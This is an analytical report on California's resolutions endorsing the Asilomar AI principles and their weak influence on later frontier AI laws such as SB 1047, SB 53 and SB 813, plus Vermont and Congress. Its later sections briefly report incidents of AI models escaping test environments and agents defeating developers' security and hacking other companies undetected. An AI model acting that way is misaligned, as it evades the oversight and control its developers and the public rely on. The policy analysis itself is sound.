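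The second recital quotes principle 20, which calls for planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and the third states that "this level of planning and management is not happening". This is a more demanding use of the principles than in ACR 215 or ACR 96, because it treats one of them as a standard and finds that AI developers have failed to meet it. But AJR 6 describes the principles only as "widely endorsed", as the letter did, and does not mention that the Legislature itself had endorsed them. That endorsement would have been Essayli's best argument in Sacramento, and he seems to have missed it because he copied a text written for a wider audience.

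AJR 6 was referred on May 11 to the same committee that later approved ACR 96 and SCR 17. The committee did not vote on the measure and reported it back "without action" in November 2024. Open States' *AJR 6* (2023) lists Essayli as the measure's only author.

### What the different results show

| | ACR 96 (Hoover) | SCR 17 (Dodd) | AJR 6 (Essayli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Legislature would do | Support the 23 Asilomar principles | Commit to "examining and implementing" the Blueprint's five principles | Urge a federal moratorium on training models beyond GPT-4 |
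| Risks named | Catastrophic and existential risks, self-improving systems, an arms race in autonomous weapons, loss of privacy | Unsafe or biased systems in health care, discrimination in hiring and credit, unchecked data collection | Propaganda, lost jobs, minds that might replace people, "loss of control of our civilization" |
| Assembly | 74–0 | Adopted unanimously, with no count published | No vote |
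| Senate | No vote | 33–0 | Never reached it |

The table is weak evidence that the Legislature accepted warnings about present harms and rejected warnings about extinction. Seventy-four members of the Assembly voted for a text that names existential risks, and no senator voted against it. Neither the Senate nor the Judiciary Committee gave a reason for not acting on it.

Procedure and timing may explain much of the difference between ACR 96 and SCR 17. Dodd introduced SCR 17 in January in the Senate, his own house. The Rules Committee sent it directly to the floor, and the Senate adopted it 18 days after its introduction. Hoover's ACR 96 followed in August and went to a policy committee. ACR 215 had taken the same route in 2018, and the Judiciary Committee had approved it without opposition, so the referral was not a sign of hostility. But it added a step late in the year, and someone had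 to push for a hearing.

Senators also had less reason to want ACR 96 than SCR 17, which stated a position the Legislature had not taken before. The Legislature had never withdrawn its 2018 endorsement of the principles, so senators who agreed with them lost nothing by ignoring ACR 96.

Party could also have mattered, because Democrats controlled the Legislature and the successful author was a Democrat, while the other two were Republicans. But Kiley had also been a Republican, and more Democrats than Republicans signed Hoover's resolution. Party is a more plausible explanation for AJR 6, which had no Democratic coauthor, though the comparison is not quite fair because AJR 6 never reached the floor, where most coauthors sign.

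AJR 6 was also the only one of the three to request something that would have noticeably affected AI companies. The committee may have thought a moratorium unwise, or Essayli may not have pressed for a hearing; the record does not show which. Both his resolution and Hoover's included principle 20, but the Assembly approved only Hoover's, which passed without debate and, unlike Essayli's, did not specify what "commensurate care" would require.

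There is also little sign that anyone treated the measures as competing proposals. The privacy committee's staff analyzed SCR 17 and ACR 96 two weeks apart and listed related legislation in each analysis. Neither list includes the other resolution or AJR 6, and only the analysis of ACR 96 mentions ACR 215. Hoover's measure stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee and failed, but the 2018 endorsement remained in place, and the committee's staff cited ACR 215 in a later analysis.

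## The resolution and California's frontier AI laws, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to guard against mass casualties and other severe harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and in 2026 he signed SB 813, which creates a system for independent safety assessments.

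All three measures deal with dangers that the Asilomar principles describe, and both houses had endorsed those principles in 2018. But a law can follow a resolution without owing anything to it. Four kinds of evidence would suggest that ACR 215 influenced a later measure:

- a citation of the resolution by the measure's author or by committee staff, or in the measure's own text
- wording from the principles that is not common elsewhere
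- legislators or outside groups that worked for both measures
- a result that other causes do not explain well

AB 459 of 2019 is strongly linked to ACR 215, because Kiley wrote both and told a committee that the bill built on the resolution. No author of a later frontier AI bill appears to have said anything similar. This is only weak evidence that the resolution didn't influence those bills, since a bill's author has no need to mention an old resolution.

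### SB 1047 and its committee analysis

The Senate Judiciary Committee, which had approved ACR 215 in 2018, heard SB 1047 on April 2, 2024. According to the committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models with similar abilities. Wiener believed the largest models so far had used about a tenth of that computation.

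Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities". These included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or do at least $500 million in damage through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer that could not rule them out could still train the model, but only with cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a "kill switch" that could shut down every copy. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

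Before discussing these provisions, the committee's staff reviewed existing frameworks for responsible AI, starting with the Asilomar principles. They wrote that ACR 215 had "added the State of California" to the list of endorsers and summarized the principles in three bullet points. In the last one, they advised readers to recognize that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential", and they emphasized those words.

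The resolution therefore came before senators as they considered rules for frontier models, which supporters of ACR 215 could fairly count as a small success. The staff did not mention ACR 96, Hoover's attempt to renew the endorsement, in the same passage, although it was awaiting a hearing in their own committee.

Other parts of the analysis suggest that the bill drew little from the resolution. The bill's computing threshold matched the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The staff compared the bill's safety requirements to commitments that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made at the White House in July 2023. Wiener argued that Congress was unlikely to act and that the bill followed "industry-leading best practices".

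The staff also passed up an obvious chance to cite the endorsement in answering Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that had dismissed the dangers as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". They could have replied that the Legislature had formally supported planning for existential risks in 2018. Instead, they pointed to the 2023 statement on extinction and to support for the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. This was the better reply, because the researchers' views are evidence about the danger, unlike a vote by legislators. But it also shows that the resolution had little authority in an argument about whether the risk was real.

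The staff's summary left out principle 22, on self-improving systems, and principle 23, on superintelligence. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" and is the closest of the principles to a precedent for the kill switch. A senator who relied on the summary would not have known that the Legislature had already endorsed principle 22.

### The "key admonition" in the AB 316 analysis

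The passage on ACR 215 appeared again in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on June 24. AB 316 barred anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI, not specifically frontier models, from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The staff's example was Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount on a flight to a funeral. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It lost and had to pay the passenger $812.02.

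In their introduction, the staff wrote that "one key admonition" of the Asilomar principles is to "recognize that [AI's] risks are potentially catastrophic or existential". They put the admonition in quotation marks, but its wording comes from their committee's own summary in the SB 1047 analysis, not from any of the 23 principles.

The nearest principle is number 21. Under the text that the California Legislature adopted, AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be subject to planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. The staff's version is stronger in that it describes the principles as affirming that AI's risks may be existential, while principle 21 leaves people to judge how large the risks are. But it calls only for recognizing the risks, not for planning or mitigation, which makes it weaker in that respect.

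The Assembly's privacy committee had made the opposite mistake in 2023, when its staff wrote that ACR 96 did not specifically address the existential threat from AI. The list was vague enough that staff in the two houses summarized it in nearly opposite ways.

The staff probably did not choose the existential risk passage with AB 316 in mind, since Principle 9, on the moral responsibility of designers and builders, would have suited a bill about liability much better. Several paragraphs of the introduction also match the SB 1047 analysis almost word for word, and both documents have the initials "CK" at the top. The staff shortened the earlier text, dropping FLI's pause letter and the extinction statement but keeping ACR 215, perhaps because an official endorsement seemed more suitable as neutral background than an open letter.

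The same initials appear on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors that the committee heard one week later. The staff argued that mandatory audits would prevent a "race to the bottom" in which competition leads companies to "skimp on safety measures". Principle 5 addresses the same concern, but the staff cited neither the principle nor ACR 215. At least two analyses since 2024 contain the passage on the resolution, and both use it as general background.

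### The veto and the expert report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, which the committee's staff reprinted in the AB 1405 analysis, he wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he also objected that the bill would impose strict standards without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

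Newsom did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. On the day of the veto, he signed SB 896, which expanded the state emergency services office's work on threats that generative AI poses to infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (Governor of California, 2024). Bill Dodd wrote both SB 896 and SCR 17, the 2023 resolution on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

Wiener and Newsom disagreed about how to identify dangerous models, and the Asilomar principles could not resolve the disagreement. Either could have cited the phrase "expected impact" in principle 21, Wiener to argue that the computing power used to train a model is a reasonable proxy for its impact, and Newsom to argue that the state should look at a model's actual uses instead.

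Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report favored public disclosure by developers, whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system and independent assessment of models.

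The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the report as an "empirical, science-based analysis" of what frontier models can do and the risks they pose. It also states that SB 53 "built on" the report's recommendations. The law contained much of the advice the governor had requested from experts the year before. This line of influence is far better documented than any that begins with ACR 215.

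The report and the Asilomar principles were each written by a small group of invited experts. But the report's group worked for a public official on a specific question and released a draft for public comment before finishing. Unlike the principles, the report also gave legislators recommendations that they could turn into legal duties.

Newsom's order of September 18, 2026, contains a long history of California's AI policy, beginning with his own executive order of September 2023. The history omits ACR 215, which is unsurprising in a governor's account of his own record, since the Legislature adopted the resolution before he took office.

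### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, also by Wiener, took effect in January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model.

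Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent danger to life, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The Governor of California (2025) adds that members of the public can also report incidents and that the law protects employees who disclose serious health and safety risks.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

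Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it. Under the version of SB 1047 that the Senate committee heard, a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labor, could have brought a $10 million penalty.

The table compares these requirements with the five Asilomar principles that come closest to them.

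| Principle | Nearest requirement in SB 53 | What SB 53 leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Race Avoidance | The same disclosure rules for every large developer | Any duty to cooperate with competitors on safety |
| 6. Safety | A published framework that the developer must follow | A minimum level of safety, and independent verification |
| 7. Failure Transparency | Reports of critical safety incidents | A duty to find out why the system failed |
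| 21. Risks | Assessment and mitigation of catastrophic risks | A separate category, or stricter duties, for existential risks |
| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Assessment of catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Specific controls on systems that improve or copy themselves |

The overlap is largest with principle 21. In 2018, a company that wanted to follow that principle had to decide for itself which risks mattered and how much planning was enough. A large developer in 2026 still chooses its own safety measures, but it knows which harms to consider, must put its plan in writing and can be penalized for breaking it.

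The 2025 law, however, treats all catastrophic risks as one category. It does not require more planning for an incident that would kill everyone than for one that would kill 51 people. Principle 21 does, because it makes the required effort depend on expected impact. The standard endorsed in 2018 was therefore stricter than the law in this respect, although it was unenforceable.

SB 53 also eases the problem behind principle 5 by giving competitors the same duties instead of relying on them to cooperate voluntarily. The benefit is limited because a developer can set itself weak standards and still comply.

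SB 53's most important omission for principle 6 is independent verification, since the principle is that systems should be "verifiably" safe where feasible. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, but the Legislature dropped the requirement. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

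Most of the other principles have no real counterpart in SB 53. The law has no provisions on sharing the wealth AI creates, on autonomous weapons or on who should benefit from superintelligence. The principles do not mention whistleblower protections or penalties, which help make the law enforceable.

The wording of SB 53 shows little sign of borrowing from the Asilomar principles. "Catastrophic" appears in both texts, but the word was common in AI policy by 2025, and the law's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion have no basis in the principles. The findings at the start of the law do not mention Asilomar. They credit the governor's expert group and note that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

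### SB 813 and the proposals of November 2026

SB 813, introduced in 2025 by Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, originally offered companies some protection from lawsuits if a private organization had certified their AI as safe. By June 2026, the bill proposed a seven-member state commission to set standards for assessing AI systems. Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026.

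Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". The state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety risks. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that California would end up with its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

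The case that the resolution influenced SB 813 is weaker than the case for SB 1047. In July 2026, the Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote a 23-page analysis of SB 813 that did not mention ACR 215 or Asilomar, although it covered the history of AI auditing from American Airlines' booking software in the 1960s to the latest essay by Anthropic's chief executive. McNerney credited the governor's expert panel with recommending independent evaluations.

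One passage in the bill's July version resembles principle 21, but the resemblance is no evidence of borrowing. The bill's "advanced safety standard" would have required a system's level of risk to be appropriate given "the severity and likelihood of potential harms". Severity and likelihood are also the two parts of principle 21's "expected impact". Risk managers in many other fields combine the two in the same way.

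FLI was not among the bill's registered supporters, but the Little Hoover Commission was. It had also registered support for AB 976, the 2019 bill to create an AI advisory commission. In 2018 the Little Hoover Commission had treated the Asilomar principles as existing state policy on sharing the benefits of AI. Its 2026 letter, as quoted by the committee's staff, refers instead to the principles of transparency, accountability and safety in its own 2024 report.

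Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued his executive order, which moved up the work of implementing them. It also asked the Government Operations Agency for further proposals, including a kill switch that independent organizations would test. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before.

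The agency's recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as a model designing the next model with no human involved.

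The 2026 proposal would be California's first real counterpart to principle 22, which calls for strict measures for every system "designed" to improve or copy itself rapidly. The proposal depends instead on what a model can do, so it could cover a system whose developers never intended it to build a successor. It would also let the state decide when a cap was necessary.

The proposal resembles the 2018 resolution, but the governor's office gave more recent reasons for it. The office cited dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, as well as companies' growing efforts to use AI to create new AI models. If any earlier resolution has a personal link to the proposals, it is SCR 17, because one of the four outside advisers, Alondra Nelson, is a former acting director of the White House office that published the Blueprint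 for an AI Bill of Rights.

The proposals are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January 2027, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he has promised to move quickly on legislation.

### Other explanations for the laws

Timing is the main reason to doubt that ACR 215 caused any of this. The endorsement had been in place since September 2018, but California's legislators do not seem to have proposed binding rules on catastrophic AI risk until after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Even the three bills of 2019, all by legislators who had signed the resolution, had no such provisions.

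Several later developments can explain California's frontier AI laws. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave legislators direct experience of what AI could do. The pause letter and the extinction statement then made it respectable to talk about the worst outcomes, and the Senate committee's staff quoted both at length in their analysis of SB 1047. Seventy-two Assembly members had added their names to Kiley's text in 2018, but skeptics would have found it much harder to dismiss the signatures of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the 2023 extinction statement.

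Regulation became easier to write once several developers had published safety frameworks, because legislators could ask the rest to do the same and argue that compliance would be manageable. Wiener made roughly this argument for SB 1047, and SB 53 relies on it even more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that advances in AI would not wait for Congress.

New advocacy groups did much of the practical work on these bills, such as writing letters and negotiating amendments. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization founded in 2020. In 2026, Encode persuaded McNerney to change SB 813 to let legislative leaders appoint some of the proposed commission's members.

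By 2026 legislators also had incidents to consider, whereas the resolution's supporters had no comparable examples in 2018. Newsom's September order refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and to AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

ACR 215 may still have helped in ways that are hard to observe. Legislators who had signed a text mentioning existential risk might have found SB 1047 less strange, and staff could cite the resolution as a precedent from the Legislature's own records. But there is no sign that the endorsement won votes for later AI bills. The Senate adopted ACR 215 by 39–0 in 2018, but passed an earlier version of SB 813, which proposed mostly voluntary standards, by 31–7.

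### What the resolution's supporters did later

Many people connected with ACR 215 were later involved in AI policy, but most of these connections mean little. Because 73 of the Assembly's 80 members signed the resolution, almost anyone who served there in mid-2018 and later rose to higher office was an author. Two coauthors are examples. Rob Bonta became Attorney General, the official who enforces SB 53, and Shirley Weber became Secretary of State and countersigned Newsom's executive order in 2026, as her office requires.

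Wiener has a similar connection to the resolution. He was a senator in August 2018 and very probably voted for it, since the California Legislature recorded only one senator who did not. McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, had not yet joined the Legislature.

FLI is the most meaningful link. It promoted the principles, celebrated the 2018 vote and later campaigned for binding rules. It supported SB 1047 and asked Wiener to make the bill stricter. The staff analysis quotes FLI's objection that the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes was "remarkably high" and would be very difficult to assess in early tests. FLI also wanted outside audits, arguing that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework".

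In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) called the veto "incredibly disappointing" and blamed "furious lobbying" by companies that did not want to be accountable to anyone. He argued that the bill only held the largest companies to voluntary commitments they had already made. Aguirre had praised the foresight of the resolution's coauthors in 2018, but he did not mention that California's Legislature had endorsed FLI's principles. Presumably he thought the companies' own commitments were a stronger argument than the Legislature's endorsement.

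FLI was pleased with SB 53, although the law required no audits and its threshold for property damage was twice the figure FLI had criticized. Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, called it "a landmark moment" but acknowledged that more work remained. Neither statement mentions the Asilomar principles. FLI had steady aims and supported both the resolution and the later bills, but this does not show that the resolution made the bills more likely, because FLI would probably have supported them without it.

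Two of the resolution's Republican authors, Kiley and Jay Obernolte, went on to the US House of Representatives, where part of the dispute over AI was whether states should regulate it at all. In May 2025 both voted for the House's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The bill was a large package of tax and spending measures, so their votes alone do not show what they thought of the moratorium. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

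Obernolte, a video game developer with a graduate degree in AI, has been much more active on the subject than Kiley. He supported the moratorium and has long argued for a single federal framework. His main reason is that differing state laws would be hardest on small companies, which cannot afford lawyers to track the rules in every state. Another argument for his position is that AI models are available in every state as soon as a developer puts them online, so one large state can in effect regulate the whole country.

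FLI also wants strong federal standards but objects to blocking state laws before those standards exist. Kleinman wrote that until then both Democratic and Republican states would have to keep "filling the void". California's government took the same side in December 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Governor Newsom's office warned in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the order threatened protections for the public, and listed the state's frontier AI rules among them.

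In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly staff's analysis of SB 813, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verification organization twice a year to check their compliance and judge whether their safety measures were adequate. A federal center would license these organizations and could refer problems to the Attorney General. These checks are stricter than those in either SB 53 or SB 813, so Obernolte's preference for federal law seems to reflect more than opposition to regulation.

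Also that month, an AI company published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under this plan, Congress would write the main state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, into federal law and then bar states from making their own. SB 53 is specific enough for Congress to copy, but ACR 215 contains no rules.

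The principles that Kiley and Obernolte endorsed in 2018 do not commit them to a position on preemption, and supporters of California's laws and of federal preemption can both cite the list. Principle 3 recommends exchanges between researchers and "policymakers" without specifying where the policymakers should work. Principle 21 requires planning for catastrophic risks without assigning the task to a state, a nation or a company.

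## Whether other legislatures followed California

When the Future of Life Institute announced the vote on ACR 215, it encouraged other governmental bodies to support the 23 principles. No other legislature appears to have done so. The closest known case is Vermont, where the institute's Anthony Aguirre presented the principles to a House committee in 2021 and the state passed a law on AI the next year.

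Another legislature could have cited the principles in passing, endorsed them as California did, or cited California's endorsement as a reason for its own. Only the last would clearly show that ACR 215 influenced it, since legislators anywhere could find the principles on FLI's website.

### Aguirre's testimony in Vermont

Vermont created an Artificial Intelligence Task Force in the spring of 2018, before California passed ACR 215. In its final report in January 2020, the task force recommended a permanent AI commission and a code of ethics.

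Brian Cina, a state representative from Burlington, addressed the subject in two bills. H.263, which he and six colleagues introduced in February 2021, covered how the state develops, uses and buys automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions or helps officials make them. H.410 dealt more broadly with the use and oversight of AI in state government.

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.263* (2021) lists six meetings on the first bill between March and May, with witnesses including two former task force members and several state officials. It does not list Aguirre or a meeting on April 28. But the committee's witness papers, in the Vermont General Assembly's *House Committee on Energy and Technology*, include three documents from him under that date: FLI's comments on the two bills, its written testimony and a copy of the Asilomar principles. Another witness's papers for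 the same day include one titled "FPF Verbal Testimony", so the committee probably did hear testimony on April 28 and listed the session under H.410 or some other heading.

H.263 probably did not name the principles. Aguirre gave the committee a separate copy, which he would hardly have needed to do if the bill had quoted them, as California's AB 594 did for two months in 2019. The principles therefore reached Vermont's legislators as a witness's exhibit, which does not amount to the committee citing or endorsing them.

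The committee's file does not show whether Aguirre mentioned California's endorsement, ACR 215, when he spoke, and the titles of his three papers do not mention California. He had good reason to bring up the resolution, which he had called "a historic step" in 2018, because legislators are often more comfortable with an idea that another state has already accepted. The committee's members could also have learned about it from Pam Greenberg of the National Conference of State Legislatures, who had given them a paper on what other states were doing about AI five days before he spoke.

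The other six papers filed on April 28 came from Jacob Appel of ORCAA, a firm that audits algorithms, and Sara Jordan of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. One of Jordan's papers covered the harms of automated decisions and how to reduce them. It was closer to the subject of H.263 than most of the Asilomar principles, none of which covers how a government should buy software.

### What Vermont's law kept

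H.263 never left the committee, and LegiScan's *VT H0263* (2021) lists it as "Introduced - Dead". That status omits the bill's merger with H.410. In *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, published by the Vermont consumer advocacy group VPIRG, Cina explained that the committee combined the two bills after a year of testimony. He described the combined bill as a response to many of the task force's recommendations and expected it to give Vermont the first state commission to monitor the government's use of AI.

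The governor approved the bill on May 24, 2022, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *H.410 (Act 132)* (2022). By then the commission had become a Division of Artificial Intelligence within the state's Agency of Digital Services, run by a director and assisted by an advisory council.

The law is still in force. The Vermont General Assembly's *Division of Artificial Intelligence* requires the division to review the AI systems that the state develops, uses or buys. The division must also propose a code of ethics and update it every year, recommend policies to legislators, and examine the state's inventory of automated decision systems for any that affect residents' legal rights. Its annual report must cover the effects of these systems on people's "liberty, finances, livelihood, and privacy interests".

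That chapter of Vermont's statutes does not mention Asilomar, FLI or California. It partly overlaps with the principles, particularly principles 12 and 13 on privacy and liberty, but these concerns are so common that the overlap is no evidence of borrowing. The chapter also requires the division to address discrimination and systems that have not been tested for bias, which the Asilomar list omits. It does not cover catastrophic risk, self-improving systems or superintelligence.

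The task force's work is a better explanation for the law than the Asilomar principles are. The task force had recommended a permanent body and a code of ethics before Aguirre testified, and the review of automated decision systems matches the subject of H.263. FLI's comments on the two bills may have changed some details, but that would be evidence of FLI's influence, not California's.

Vermont also chose its advisers differently from FLI. The advisory council now has 16 members, including the head of the state's American Civil Liberties Union, the executive director of racial equity, and people chosen by associations of social workers, doctors and teachers. Members should have experience with AI only "to the extent possible", whereas expertise in AI was one of the main reasons people were invited to Asilomar. The law requires the council to consult "relevant national bodies" and names one,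 a federal advisory committee.

In September 2023, the State of Vermont Artificial Intelligence Council published the *State of Vermont Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*. The code sets minimum requirements for the state's AI systems and calls for more scrutiny of systems with a direct impact than of those with an indirect one. Vermont thus has ethical standards for its own use of AI, as AB 594's final text would have required in California, but it did not first endorse another group's list of principles.

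### House Resolution 153

The measure in Congress most likely to have been influenced by ACR 215 is House Resolution 153. Brenda Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it on February 27, 2019, less than six months after California filed its resolution. One of her eight original cosponsors, Ro Khanna, represents part of Silicon Valley.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Supporting the development of guidelines for ethical development of artificial intelligence* (2019) mentions neither the Asilomar principles nor California. The only set of principles it cites is the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, which G7 leaders adopted in 2018. By the three tests above, it does not count as following California.

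Its recitals are nevertheless surprisingly similar to Kiley's:

| Subject | ACR 215 (2018) | H. Res. 153 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | "rapidly increasing competency" in image and speech recognition, autonomous vehicles and learning games | "increasing competency" in image and speech recognition, autonomous driving and mastering games |
| Industries | AI will disrupt healthcare, law, finance, manufacturing and education | AI could alter all of these, plus retail, energy and transportation |
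| Benefits | AI could greatly improve well-being | AI could "enhance wellbeing" and foster economic growth |

Both texts cover the three subjects in the same order, and both use the phrase "increasing competency" at the start of a list of the same examples. The phrase suggests a connection more strongly than the order or the examples do, because the order is natural for an introduction to AI, and image recognition and games were standard examples at the time. Whoever drafted the federal text may have drawn on ACR 215, or the two drafters may have used a common source. FLI could have been that source, but nothing in the federal text establishes this.

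If the drafter of the federal resolution did use ACR 215, they replaced its 23 principles with ten aims of their own. Several of these overlap with the Asilomar list, such as privacy, transparency and accountability, but others have no equivalent there, including lifelong learning and helping "women and underrepresented or marginalized populations". The tenth aim, the "safety, security, and control of AI systems now and in the future", is the closest to the longer-term principles. The resolution does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an arms race.

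The resolution died in the House science committee, according to LegiScan's *US HR153* (2019), which lists 11 sponsors, all Democrats. In December 2020 the House did adopt a statement on AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1250* (2020). Members again wrote their own list, giving the House's view of the principles that should guide the national AI strategy.

### Searches for other measures

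Two English-language web searches and a list of similar bills help to show whether any other legislature cited or endorsed the principles. The list appears in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill ACR96* (2023), and the database generates it automatically.

| Search | Terms or method | Relevant measures found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | "Asilomar", "artificial intelligence", "resolution", "state legislature", "whereas" | ACR 215 and ACR 96 | Missed AB 594 and AJR 6 |
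| National parliaments | "Asilomar", "parliament", "motion" or "bill", "explanatory memorandum" | None | English only |
| LegiPlex | Bills similar to ACR 96, as of June 2025 | ACR 215, AB 594 and AJR 6 | Could miss a brief mention in a long bill |

At least four California measures have named the principles in some version of their text, but the first search found only two of them. It could easily have missed a bill in another state too.

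LegiPlex is better evidence against close copies, because it listed all three of the other California measures. It also listed five unrelated or loosely related ones, including a Texas bill on guidelines for animal shelters, a resolution for the 50th anniversary of the Association of California Symphony Orchestras, and two New Jersey resolutions urging AI companies to protect whistleblowers. If another state in the database had copied Kiley's resolution, the copy should have ranked well above the Texas bill.

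It is therefore very unlikely that another state legislature adopted a version of ACR 215 before mid-2025, and fairly likely that none has endorsed the principles in any form. Passing mentions are harder to rule out, especially in staff analyses and hearing transcripts, which none of these searches covered systematically.

The result for other countries is much less certain. Legislators in many countries attach a long explanation to a bill, often surveying international documents on the subject, and such a survey could easily include the Asilomar principles. An English search would miss a mention in Spanish or Portuguese. But it would be surprising if such a mention also cited a resolution from one American state.

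### Why other legislatures did not copy the resolution

No other legislature seems to have tried to adopt Kiley's resolution, although American states often copy one another's laws. Difficulty and expense cannot explain this, because the text carried no costs and would have needed almost no changes to work in Oregon or Ohio.

The resolution did not spread partly because few legislators elsewhere are likely to have heard of it, as it received little publicity. Measures tend to spread between states when an organization sends legislators a draft and finds sponsors for it, and there is no sign that FLI did this. In Vermont, it commented on bills that legislators had already written.

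Governments also began to write their own principles. The G7 had already published its vision for AI when ACR 215 passed. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles with the support of 42 countries, including the United States. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, and the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights a year later. A legislator who wanted to endorse a list of principles could now choose one that governments had approved, without having to explain why a private conference should guide public policy.

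Lawmakers' choices support this explanation. Lawrence's resolution cited the G7, and the California Legislature committed to the Blueprint in 2023 while the renewal of its Asilomar endorsement stalled in the Senate. But the rival lists don't fully explain why other legislatures didn't adopt the Asilomar principles. The Asilomar list had little official competition in the eight months between the filing of ACR 215 and the OECD's announcement. Most state legislatures met during that time, and none of them took it up.

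State legislators were also becoming more interested in a problem that the principles did not address. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* reported that states were introducing a record number of bills on automated decisions in 2021. The bills responded to fears of racial bias and unfair outcomes in areas such as housing and insurance, and most prioritized limiting what governments could use or buy. A legislator with those fears would have gained little from endorsing the Asilomar principles. Vermont's H.263 was one of these bills, which may be why the state's final law resembles them much more than it does the Asilomar principles.

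Few AI bills became law in those years. BSA, a trade association for software companies, counted 125 state bills on AI and automated decisions in 2022, of which six passed. Most of the six, including Vermont's, created commissions or task forces. Another, in Idaho, denies legal personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. These figures explain the shortage of laws better than the shortage of endorsements, because a resolution is far easier to pass than a bill. But they do show that states wanting to take modest action on AI usually chose to study it.

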